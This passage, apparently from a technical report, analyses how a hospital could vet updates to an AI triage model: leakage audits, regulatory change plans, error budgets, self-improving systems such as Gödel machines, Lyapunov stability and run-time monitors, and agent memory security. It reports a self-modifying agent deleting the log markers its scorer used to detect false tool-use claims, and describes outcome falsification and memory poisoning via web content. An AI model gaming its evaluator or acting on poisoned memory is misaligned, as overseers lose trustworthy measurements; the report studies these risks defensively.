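$$\text{training loss} = \text{task loss} + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1)\right].$$

The strength of the penalty is set by $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, leakage fell to 1.6–3.3% for the three Qwen updates and 2.7–5.2% for the three Llama updates. No ordinary LoRA update could be shown to leak less than 5%, but all six anchored updates could be, using the best of the tested strengths and 200 to 1,750 unlabelled inputs. The policy figures overstate the benefit of anchoring, because it also removed the accidental rule about option letters. Compared with the shuffled version of the policy update, anchoring cut leakage by a factor of about four.

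The inputs in $A$ must have the same format as the traffic the hospital wants to protect. Anchoring on ordinary chat text left leakage at 8–30%, while multiple-choice questions from unrelated sources worked nearly as well as questions from the test pool. Full fine-tuning also needed a very small learning rate, and Mistral-7B didn't reach the 5% level reliably with any setting.

Anchoring can also reduce an update's benefit. On 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary medical update improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the anchored versions improved it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring didn't reduce Llama's gain, which was only about 1 point. When the researchers repeated their audits of other training methods and model sizes on fresh questions, 12 of 13 anchored updates passed, but for three of the 12 they couldn't confirm that the update still had its intended effect. An update that does nothing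 has no leakage, so the hospital needs labelled cases inside the scope to check whether the candidate is worth installing.

An average over all outside traffic can also hide high leakage in a small group. One anchored version of the false-facts update had leakage of only 5.3% for Qwen and 7.3% for Llama, but it changed about 90% of the answers to questions about closely related facts, which made up 3.6% of the traffic. The hospital should therefore set a separate leakage limit for stroke patients. The method offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can hide a harmful change inside the scope, where the audit doesn't count changes.

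### Written answers and open-ended chat

All these figures are for choices among a few fixed options. Usama and Qadir also let the models write out their answers to multiple-choice questions, and the results mostly held. The six anchored updates changed 1.6–3.4% of written answers. Five met the 5% limit under the open-tolerance bound, and all six passed the test for a single declared tolerance.

The approach failed on open-ended chat. The researchers gave the models 2,000 ordinary prompts and asked a larger language model whether each pair of responses had the same substance. Rerunning the unchanged incumbent in different batches altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's. Rounding differences have a larger effect on long responses because one different word early on can change the rest. Ordinary updates changed 40–51% of responses and anchored updates changed 23–40%,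 so none could meet even a 10% limit. These percentages are approximate because nobody compared the larger model's judgements with those of people.

Software that fixes the order of additions would make the incumbent give the same responses each time it runs on the same inputs, but chat updates probably still wouldn't pass. The researchers also added a tiny random change to the weights and ran the result in exactly the same batches as the incumbent, and the substance of 23–28% of responses still changed. The hospital can audit the triage model's urgency level this way, but not a long written explanation.

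### Changes that regulators accept in advance

Regulators in the United States and the European Union already accept some changes that a maker declares beforehand. In the US, a medical device maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned modifications without a new application for each one.

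The FDA therefore examines the plan and its methods before the updates exist, and the manufacturer produces the validation results later. The agency's summary of the guidance includes no leakage limit or specific statistical test. A manufacturer could propose a leakage audit as one of its validation methods, but it would also need labelled cases to show that the changed decisions are safe and effective.

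The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements, and to undergo a new one after any "substantial modification". *Article 43* of the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes.

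The exception remains in the Act after this year's revision, which took effect on 27 July according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) replaces paragraph 3 of Article 43 but leaves paragraph 4, which contains the exception, unchanged. It also postpones the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

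The exception may not cover the hospital's update. Recital 128 describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but this supplier trains a new version on its own premises and delivers it as a file. The hospital and supplier should settle whether the exception applies before relying on it.

Usama and Qadir argue that both sets of rules presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the maker said it would. This is a reasonable reading of the rules' purpose, but neither Article 43 nor the FDA's summary explicitly calls for such evidence after each update. The EU exception depends on documentation and on the original assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. In either system, the regulator or assessor already has a plan that fixes the scope on a known date, so publishing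 a hash would add little. Measuring leakage would be more useful, because a maker can follow its approved plan and still change decisions that the plan doesn't mention.

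## Repeated and self-made updates

A hospital that lets its triage model change will probably receive a new candidate every few months, and some AI systems now write their own updates much more often. The gate's errors build up over a long series of updates, as they do over a supplier's retries. If 100 harmful updates each face an independent test with a 5% error, the chance that at least one gets through is

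$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

One response is to require a mathematical proof before every change, because a valid proof has no error rate that could build up in this way.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out this idea for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. One part of the program acts in the world. Another part searches for a rewrite together with a proof that

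$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching}),$$

where $u$ is expected utility, a formal measure of the program's future success. When the search finds such a pair, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the utility function. Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that rewriting now is better than waiting for the current searcher to find something else. The program therefore won't take a small gain if a provably larger one is worth waiting for, but there may be a much better program that the searcher would never find.

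Consistency is also too weak an assumption for a guarantee about a real machine, because axioms can be false without contradicting each other. If one axiom is that the memory never loses a bit, but the real memory sometimes does, the program could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove with the time and memory it has. Some proofs should be easy, such as showing that it is worth spending a moment to double the speed of part of the proof search. For a triage model, the proof would need axioms about future patients that are both true and detailed enough to determine which model is better, and nobody knows how to write those. Schmidhuber adds that on real hardware, which makes errors, theorems hold only with some probability. This brings back a chance of error that can build up over repeated updates.

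### The Löbian obstacle

Another problem arises when the new version will itself approve later changes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a program acts only after it proves, in a proof system $T$, that the action is safe, and it is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Write $\varphi$ for "this action is safe" and $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The program then has to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every action.

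Löb's theorem, from 1955, makes this impossible in any useful form. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, a system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only if it can prove $\varphi$. The argument uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and states "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$":

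1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves that it proves $L$. Combining the two gives a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
2. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, it can conclude $\Box L \to \varphi$, which is just $L$.
3. $T$ has now proved $L$, so it proves $\Box L$ as well, and $\varphi$ follows.

A program that trusted its own proof system about every action could therefore "prove" every action safe, including dangerous ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. The successor would then save little work, because the original program would have to find every safety proof first.

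A Gödel machine probably meets this obstacle whenever the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. Schmidhuber responds to worries about later changes by arguing that the proof for the first rewrite already covers them. Löb's theorem suggests that the machine will often be unable to find such a proof.

The several ways around the obstacle all have drawbacks. A program can give its successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But each successor's system must be weaker than the last, so a program that starts ten levels up can approve only ten generations. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor only help find proofs, not act, or limiting which parts of its code a program may rewrite. Both restrictions rule out much of the possible improvement. The paper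 also builds extended formal systems that can affirm their own soundness, though in a weaker sense than truth.

Another option is to change the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that three common rules, together with self-referential sentences, are enough to derive Löb's theorem, and that this makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. It proposes two replacement logics. Any logic that avoids this derivation must weaken at least one of the rules or restrict self-referential sentences.

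Reasoning with probabilities may be more promising. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way. The paper sketches basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one generation to the next. These results are at an early stage, and trust based on probabilities can be misplaced.

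The hospital can avoid this problem more simply by keeping the gate outside the system it checks. If people run a checking program that no update can alter, that program never has to prove its own trustworthiness. They still need good reasons to trust it, but those reasons can come from outside the program.

### A total error budget

Without proofs, the hospital is back to tests with error rates and has to stop the errors from adding up. It can set a total error probability $\delta$ for the whole series and give the $k$-th test a share $\delta_k$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

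$$\Pr[\text{any harmful update is ever accepted}] \le \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \delta_k.$$

The hospital doesn't know how many updates will come, so it needs an endless list of shares with a finite sum. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the shares

$$\delta_k = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

add up to exactly $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the first test gets about 0.030, the tenth about 0.0003 and the hundredth about 0.000003.

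The later tests need only modestly more data, although they look extremely strict. With Hoeffding's bound, the number of cases for a given margin is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta_k)$, so the tenth test needs about 2.3 times as many cases as the first, and the hundredth about 3.6 times as many. If the hospital knows that it will consider at most ten candidates, it can instead set every $\delta_k$ to 0.005, which reduces the number of cases the later tests need.

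Rejected candidates also use up their shares of the error budget, because the gate could have wrongly accepted any of them. The hospital also can't keep the original guarantee if it starts a new 5% budget every year. With independent errors at that rate, the chance of at least one harmful acceptance over 20 years would be 64%.

Losses that the hospital has agreed to tolerate can add up despite an error budget. Suppose a non-inferiority test allows a loss of one point, and ten updates in a row each lose just under a point. Every test result can be correct, yet the model ends up almost ten points worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical software in 2021 under the name "bio-creep". The remedy is to compare each candidate with both the incumbent and a fixed earlier model, such as the one the hospital first approved.

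### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, keep the Gödel machine's loop of self-made changes but replace the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. A proposer suggests each change, and the gate accepts it only if the evidence shows an improvement. Let $\mu_k$ be the candidate's true average gain at the $k$-th test and $H_k$ everything that happened before that test. The guarantee, as a revised version of the paper presents it, needs two conditions:

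$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid H_k] \le \alpha_k \ \text{ whenever } \mu_k \le 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

The probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is then at most $\delta$. The first condition includes the history because a self-improving system uses earlier results to choose its next candidate. This condition holds if the system fixes the candidate, the incumbent and the test before drawing fresh test cases. If the objective also stays the same and the system installs exactly the model it tested, the true score never falls, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

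One rule in the first version of the paper broke the condition on individual tests. It measured evidence as a stake that grows through bets, as in the leakage audit, and accepted a candidate when the stake reached $1/\delta$, which is 20 at $\delta = 0.05$. The rule didn't reset the stake between candidates, so if a good update had raised it to 40, a harmful one could lower it to 25 and still pass. In the revised version, each candidate's test starts with a stake of 1.

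The revision also withdraws some early results. The first version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but a properly matched comparison gives 1.5. Wu and colleagues also no longer count an accepted update on the similar CIFAR-10 dataset as certified, because the lower bounds they had plotted were negative.

The new experiments compare three ways of accepting changes, each over 2,000 simulated series of updates. In one experiment, where the system adjusts a program that calculates integrals, accepting whatever looked better in a small preliminary test led to at least one harmful update in 76.5% of the series. SGM had none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%, and its final program solved 77.7% of the problems instead of 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each candidate, without a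 shared budget, also led to no harmful updates and needed slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. When the calculations had to be more accurate, even the preliminary test alone led to no harmful updates.

A second experiment tested artificial updates with known effects in series of 40 rounds. SGM accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 0.15–0.20% of the series, compared with 3.4–4.0% for the plain 5% test. Almost all the difference came from changes with no effect. The plain test let a harmful change through in at most one series out of 2,000, and it finished with better models because it also accepted more of the good changes. The 99.4% figure at the start applies only if every candidate is harmful and has the full 5% chance of passing. Real candidates may be far from that worst case, in which case a budget gives less protection than the figure suggests. The budget is most useful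 when a proposer may keep producing bad candidates that are hard to tell from good ones.

The experiments also show that a better candidate is less likely to be accepted if the sample size stays fixed while the shares shrink. With up to 512 comparisons, a candidate that beats the incumbent in 55% of them has a 24% chance of being accepted at the first budgeted test, 4.6% at the tenth and 1.0% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test could reach only 14.6% at the tenth. Wu and colleagues prove that in this setting the system will accept only a finite number of updates, however long it runs. Later candidates therefore need more evidence. With about 2,100 comparisons, a standard test would accept the same candidate 90% of the time, even at the tenth attempt.

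Wu and colleagues also ran the whole loop once on a real network, an image classifier for 100 kinds of object. In each round they trained the current model further at three learning rates and tested the best result on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and became the current model. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the test showed no gain, so the gate rejected it. On 12,804 separate images, the rejected model and the current one were almost equally accurate. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two tests are too few to show whether the long-run error stays within its budget. A plain 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate.

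### SEA and its control condition

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a similar gate to an agent that repairs software. The system, SEA, never changes the weights of its language model. Its "adapter" is a set of probabilities for choosing among short strategy instructions, such as one to find the fault and edit early. The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools and step limits. Each change to the harness creates a new version. A frozen model and a versioned harness are easy to check with hashes and to restore after a bad update.

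SEA's gate for harness changes runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for the possibility that the change alters the situations the agent meets. The shares of its error budget are

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{Z\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39.$$

If $Z$ were 2, the shares would add up to $1.69\delta$ and exceed the budget. This gate also accepts changes that may make the agent slightly worse, up to a set tolerance, so small losses could build up unless someone compares the agent with a fixed earlier version.

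Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. An agent solves a task if its repair passes the project's own tests. To isolate the effect of SEA's algorithms, the control agent had the same surrounding software and strategy instructions but ran with all the algorithms off. With the algorithms on, the number of solved tasks rose from 24 to 28 for the model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 for GPT-5.5.

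These gains don't show whether the gate for harness changes helps, because Sengupta had switched it off in both runs. One round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the other scheduled algorithms combined. In a separate run with only this gate on, GPT-5.5 solved 36 tasks, but the gate accepted no changes. That run therefore repeated the control condition, in which the agent had solved 29 tasks, and the difference was due to chance. Because this difference is larger than either gain, the experiment can't establish that the algorithms helped.

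Each statistical tool in SEA has a published proof, but Sengupta acknowledges that the guarantee is unproven when the system proposes its own changes and affects its own data. The gate may also reject changes indefinitely.

### Selection without a proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, drops both the proof and the error bound. It leaves its language model frozen and rewrites the agent code around the model. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the working versions in an archive, from which it chooses parents for further changes. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

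The archive has an advantage over a single line of updates because the search can return to an older version when a branch turns out badly. It can also keep a version that scores worse now but may lead to a better one later, which a strict gate would reject. But picking the highest score from many versions exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose 80 versions all have a true success rate of 40%, and each is tested on its own random set of 200 tasks. The highest score would typically be about 48%. This effect is too small to explain a rise from 20% to 50%, but it could easily produce the last few points, so the winner still needs a separate test on fresh cases.

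### An evaluator that changes with the system

All these methods depend on a measure of success, and their guarantees lose their meaning if the system can change that measure. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce cases in which the agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims.

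Changing how models are scored can do damage even if nobody cheats. Suppose model A is right for 90% of adults and 80% of children, and model B for 85% of adults and 90% of children. If the hospital's score gives adults 80% of the weight, A scores 88 and B scores 86. If it weights the groups equally, A scores 85 and B scores 87.5. A system that can change this weighting along with the model could switch between A and B forever and record an improvement each time, even if every test is correct and the error budget is never exceeded.

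The Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the change is provably better according to the old one. Statistical gates have no such built-in protection. Wu and colleagues state that an error budget can't repair a changed evaluator, a badly chosen objective or contaminated test data. They also warn that a system given repeated feedback from one fixed pool of cases may learn that pool without improving elsewhere.

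SEA has its language model write tests from the description of a fault and keeps only those that the faulty software fails. These tests guide the repair, and the project's own tests measure the final result. The separate final tests are essential because wrong repairs sometimes pass the self-written ones. For example, a repair that deletes the feature containing the fault would pass a test that checks only whether the program crashes. Sengupta admits in his section on limitations that such false passes occur, although he writes elsewhere that a bad self-written test can never make a wrong repair look correct.

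The hospital can apply the same separation. It should keep the scoring program, the test cases and the error budget where neither the model nor the supplier can write to them, and check their hashes before each test. If the score needs to change, the hospital's own staff should decide that separately and keep reporting the old score beside the new one. A supplier with both a new model and a new scoring program should have to submit them separately.

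## Stability of models that keep learning

A triage model that adjusted its weights after every patient could produce hundreds of candidate updates a day, far too many to test one by one. The hospital might instead ask for evidence that the learning process is stable. "Stable" has three common meanings here: the weights and errors stay within limits while the model learns, the model keeps its old skills, or a small change in a patient's data causes only a small change in the answer. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, its weights could stay within limits while it forgets how to recognise a stroke. Control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves, mostly offers guarantees about weights and errors.

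### A Lyapunov function for one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ with a target value $w^*$, and each update moves the weight by a fraction $c$ of the distance to the target:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + c\,(w^* - w_t).$$

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from the desired state. It is zero in that state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. Here we can use the squared distance, $V_t = (w_t - w^*)^2$. Substituting the update gives

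$$V_{t+1} = (1-c)^2\, V_t,$$

which shrinks exactly when $c$ lies between 0 and 2. If the weight starts 8 away from its target, $c = 0.5$ gives distances of 8, 4 and 2. With $c = 1.5$ the distances are the same, but the weight overshoots each time. With $c = 2.5$ they grow to 12 and then 18.

An attacker could choose the target, for instance by falsifying the outcomes from which the model learns. By the same calculation, the squared distance to the attacker's target would shrink when $c$ is between 0 and 2, and the weight would converge to the wrong value.

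If the target moves by up to $d$ per step and $c$ is at most 1, the distance between the weight and the target eventually settles to at most about $d/c$. With $d = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, that is 0.1. Many stability proofs show only that the error ends up within a fixed range, not that it vanishes. An attacker can exploit this by moving the target slowly. After 1,000 steps of 0.01 in the same direction, the target has moved by 10 and the weight has followed it, while the error has stayed within its bound.

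A model with many weights raises a further problem. Suppose its score is $w^{\top}x$ for a patient with data $x$, and let $e = w^* - w$. An update that corrects a fraction $c$ of the error in the score changes the squared distance as follows:

$$\|e_{t+1}\|^2 = \|e_t\|^2 - c\,(2-c)\,\frac{(x^{\top}e_t)^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The condition on $c$ is the same, but the model learns nothing from a patient for whom $x^{\top}e = 0$. If the patients are too alike, some errors in the weights never affect the scores. Persistent excitation is the requirement that the data keep varying enough to reveal weight errors in every direction.

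### Update laws proved before use

Engineers can design a learning rule around a Lyapunov function and prove, before using it, that its updates keep the system within bounds. Such a rule has no step for accepting or rejecting individual updates.

*LyLA-Therm* (Akbari, Patil and Dixon, 2025) describes a controller that steers a physical system while a deep network learns how that system behaves. The update rule adds random changes to the usual error correction so that the network explores, and reduces them as the steering improves. A projection limits the size of the weights. It leaves updates unchanged while the weights are well inside the limit. In a thin layer at the edge, it removes a growing share of any outward movement, until it removes all of it at the outer boundary. This limit restricts only the size of the weights, unlike the certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, which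 concern the network's behaviour.

The random changes make the guarantee probabilistic. Akbari and colleagues rely on a lemma from earlier work, which states that

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{s \ge t} V(s) \ge \ell\Big] \le \frac{V(0)}{m} + \frac{V(0)}{\ell}\,e^{-k_1 t} + \frac{k_2}{k_1 \ell}.$$

Here $k_1$ is the rate at which learning reduces $V$, $k_2$ is the amount that noise adds, and $m$ is the level up to which the analysis holds. The left side is the chance that $V$ reaches $\ell$ at any time after $t$. The lemma can't be right in general. A counterexample is a single weight that noise keeps pushing around its target with a standard deviation of 1. For $\ell = 10$ and a very large $m$, once $t is large enough, the formula puts the chance that the weight ever again strays more than 3.2 from its target at no more than about 10%, but the weight is certain to do so if it runs for long enough. If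 the conditions hold at every level of $V$, the bound is valid at any one chosen moment, which is a much weaker guarantee for a model in continuous service.

In simulations of a system with five variables, the method reduced steering errors by about 20% compared with a version without the random changes.

Persistent excitation is hard to arrange, and *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can verify it while a nonlinear system is running. The paper uses concurrent learning, which stores past measurements and replays them during later updates, so the data need to be varied enough only over a finite period. It also gives an example of weights that no data can identify. If a network computes $w_1 w_0 x$, the weights 2 and 3 give the same outputs as 1 and 6. The paper's method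 deals with this by limiting the search to a chosen region and penalising large weights.

Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, extends the approach to networks that predict how a system moves over time. His method, NODE-CL, stores short recordings of real motion. It starts the model from the beginning of each recording, compares the predicted path with the measured one, and updates the weights $\hat\theta$ continuously:

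$$\dot{\hat\theta} = \mathrm{proj}_{\Gamma}\big(\hat\theta,\ \alpha\,\Xi - k_\sigma \hat\theta\big).$$

The term $\Xi$ is the direction that reduces the prediction error, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The term $-k_\sigma\hat\theta$ pulls the weights gently towards zero, and the gain matrix $\Gamma$ sets how fast the weights move in each direction. Patil proves that the distance between the weights and their ideal values shrinks exponentially until only a leftover error remains.

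The size of that leftover depends on the data. Without excitation, its bound is more than twice the size limit set for the ideal weights. If that limit is 10, the bound exceeds 20, but two sets of weights of size 10 or less can't be more than 20 apart anyway. The theorem then adds practically nothing to what the projection already guarantees. Patil acknowledges that no learning rule can narrow down the weights without excitation.

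The component of NODE-CL that Patil calls a gate regulates only the gain and never accepts or rejects a change to the weights. Informative data normally lower the gain, and the gate switches off this reduction as the gain nears a set minimum. A separate rule selects which recordings to store based on whether they add information. It doesn't check whether the measurements are genuine, so a forged recording could pass.

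Patil tested NODE-CL on four simulated machines, using networks with 73 to 162 weights. On a pendulum, its typical prediction error was 0.035 with clean measurements and 0.038 with noisy ones, while the error of an earlier concurrent-learning method rose from 0.195 to 1.642. On a two-link arm called the acrobot, its error with clean data was 1.55, slightly worse than the 1.52 of the model it started from. With a 356-weight network, no method learned to predict a simulated swimmer in the time allowed.

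The theorem doesn't automatically cover these runs. Patil chose the settings for performance and reports that the method stayed stable well below the thresholds the proof requires. The proof also treats learning as continuous, but a computer learns in steps. For the single weight above, continuous learning is stable at any positive speed, but stepwise learning can overshoot and diverge.

### Run-time monitors for NASA's F-15

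A monitor checks the system while it learns and intervenes if something looks wrong. NASA used monitors in the 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network learned in flight to compensate for failures such as a jammed tail surface. Larson, Burken and colleagues write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the learning rule came with a Lyapunov proof that the network's weights and tracking errors would stay bounded. NASA still added monitors because the network ran on a single processor with no backup, and the proof did not cover a processor that failed to follow the learning rule.

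The worst case was a faulty command that moved a control surface rapidly and held it there. The first monitor tracked quantities such as acceleration and returned the aircraft to conventional control if any of them exceeded a limit. When the engineers inserted a faulty pitch command, the monitor acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, even though the aircraft's response was unacceptable.

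The engineers then added a "floating limiter" that monitors the network's commands instead. It places a slow-moving window around the command. The command can change at full speed inside the window, but if it keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter holds it back and stops the network's learning. If the limiter holds the command back for 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the aircraft returns to conventional control. In the pitch test, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

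The engineers tested the limiter by running each simulated manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the fault half a second later each time, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. In a few cases the limiter switched the network off too readily, mostly during the most severe failures, when the pilot would need the network most. The engineers avoided this in the simulations by replacing scripted control movements with recordings of human pilots' movements.

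The limiter constrains the network's commands without assessing its weights. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* ("V&V" means verification and validation), by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, describes a monitor for a network from the same NASA programme. The monitor calculates four "Lyapunov-like" functions, which measure how well the network's internal map fits the incoming data. A second tool draws a boundary around data from normal flight and flags anything outside it.

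They tested both on a flight simulator. When they jammed a tail surface, the monitor's values jumped and then fell back close to zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds. Recovery took longer when they removed half of a wing surface. The jump shows that the network is adapting, but not whether the adaptation is good or bad. A gate that rejected every update during a jump would stop the network from learning about the failure. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* uses how unusual the data are, and for how long, to separate brief disturbances from failures, and attaches a confidence measure to each of the network's outputs.

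A low value is also weak evidence of safety. These functions compare the network with the data it receives, because nobody knows the ideal weights while the system is running. If the data are false, the value can still fall to zero as the network learns the data.

The floating limiter is probably the better example for a hospital to follow. A monitor that waited for patients to be harmed would act too late, as the first monitor did. The hospital could limit how quickly the share of patients marked "urgent" may change. If the share kept reaching that limit, the software would stop the learning and restore the approved weights. A real surge in emergencies could also trigger the reset, so staff would need a way to review the decision.

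### Drifting data

*Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Lyapunov analysis to classifiers that combine text and images while the data change over time. The controller monitors errors at run time and adjusts the learning, but does not accept or reject updates. It raises the learning rate when the error rises, and gives more weight to the part of the classifier, text or image, that has been more accurate.

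Pan and colleagues' Lyapunov function is half the squared prediction error, so their theorem limits the error, not the weights. Under the theorem, the error eventually stays within a fixed range if the data change slowly enough, and falls to zero if the data stop changing. The second claim is too strong, because they assume that the model can reach the lowest possible error, which may not be zero. If two patients with identical records need different urgency levels, no model can predict both correctly. The theorem also requires "appropriately small" controller settings without giving values that a hospital could check.

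The drift assumption limits the size of the drift but not its direction, so an attacker can satisfy the assumption by falsifying outcomes gradually. A sudden attack may speed up the harm, because the false outcomes raise the measured error and the controller responds by learning from them faster. If the error is growing because the learning rate is already too high, as with $c = 2.5$, raising the rate also makes the problem worse. The controller therefore depends on its upper limit on the learning rate. Pan and colleagues tested the controller on one dataset of text and image misinformation, where the error fluctuated but remained contained.

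### Large networks and language models

In *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim, that a multilayer network that keeps learning while in use converges to a unique set of ideal weights. They correctly observe that zero prediction error doesn't guarantee this convergence, because many sets of weights can produce the same outputs. They propose using either persistent excitation or damping (a steady pull on the weights) to determine which set the network reaches.

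Shen and colleagues' proof for damping contains an error. Their learning rule pulls each weight towards zero, but when they rewrite it in terms of the distance to the ideal weights, they drop a constant, which makes the pull appear to be towards the ideal weights. If the data pull a weight towards 10 with strength 0.9 and damping pulls it towards 0 with strength 0.1, the weight settles at 9 instead of 10. Patil's theorem includes this effect in its leftover error. Damping can still help to keep weights bounded, but it doesn't generally produce the convergence they claim.

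Their formula for persistent excitation also multiplies two matrices in the wrong order. As written, the formula is satisfied by a model that computes $w_1 + w_2$. But raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves that model's output unchanged, so the data cannot determine each weight. Under the correct condition, a model with 8 billion weights would need at least 1.6 billion patients in every learning window if each patient provides five target scores.

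The theorem has two more conditions. The activation functions, which transform the numbers inside each layer, must be strictly monotonic, meaning they always rise or always fall. Swish, which many language models use, doesn't meet this condition because it falls to about −0.28 before rising. There must also be a smooth one-to-one correspondence between each layer's weights and the network's outputs at every moment, which is impossible if the layer has more weights than the network has outputs.

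Shen and colleagues report no experiments. They point out that simulations of fluids and structures also consist of huge numbers of similar parts, but those simulations can become unstable too if their time steps are too long. They extend their claim to transformers by calling them "sparse variants" of the networks they analyse, but transformers still have the problem of equivalent weights. A standard attention layer multiplies two of its weight matrices together, so doubling one and halving the other leaves its output unchanged.

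None of these results establishes stable learning for a whole language model. NODE-CL's gain matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. A hospital that wants its model to keep learning while in use could freeze everything except the last layer, which had 15,360 weights in the earlier example. The gain matrix for that layer would be about 1 GB. If the layer predicts numerical scores, those scores depend linearly on its weights, so the simple condition on $c$ applies when the target scores are consistent. Excitation would require at least 3,072 sufficiently different patients in each window, one for each of the layer's inputs. A busy hospital might manage that, but its staff would still have to check the outcomes from which the layer learns.

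## Authenticating what an agent writes to its memory

A hospital can also let its system learn while in use without changing any weights. Suppose it builds the triage model into an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and lets it use tools to search the web, order a test or send a message. The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent saves notes in an external memory and reads them later.

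Every note an agent writes to its memory is an update, but a check designed for weights would not suit it. The supplier sends new weights every few months and signs them once, whereas an agent may write hundreds of notes a day, drawing on patients, staff, other programs and web pages. The agent also rereads its notes and summarises them into new ones, so a sentence from a stranger's website can end up in a note that the agent itself wrote and signed. People can, however, read, trace and delete a note, which they can't do with a fact spread across billions of weights.

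### From a stored note to an action

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covers six stages of memory: writing, storage, retrieval, action, sharing and deletion. A harmful note may enter the store in one conversation and affect an action weeks later in another, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time can't connect the note to the action.

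When the agent writes a note, a check can identify the writer and reject unauthorized ones, but nobody knows yet how the agent will use the note. At retrieval, a check can confirm that the note is unaltered and suits the current request. Just before an action, a check can test whether the notes behind it are reliable enough for that action. For example, an agent might reasonably repeat a clinic's opening hours from an unverified web page, but it shouldn't send a patient's records to an address from the same page.

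This last check has to distinguish whether a memory influenced an action from whether it justified the action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. Its review of 71 works found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

### MemLineage

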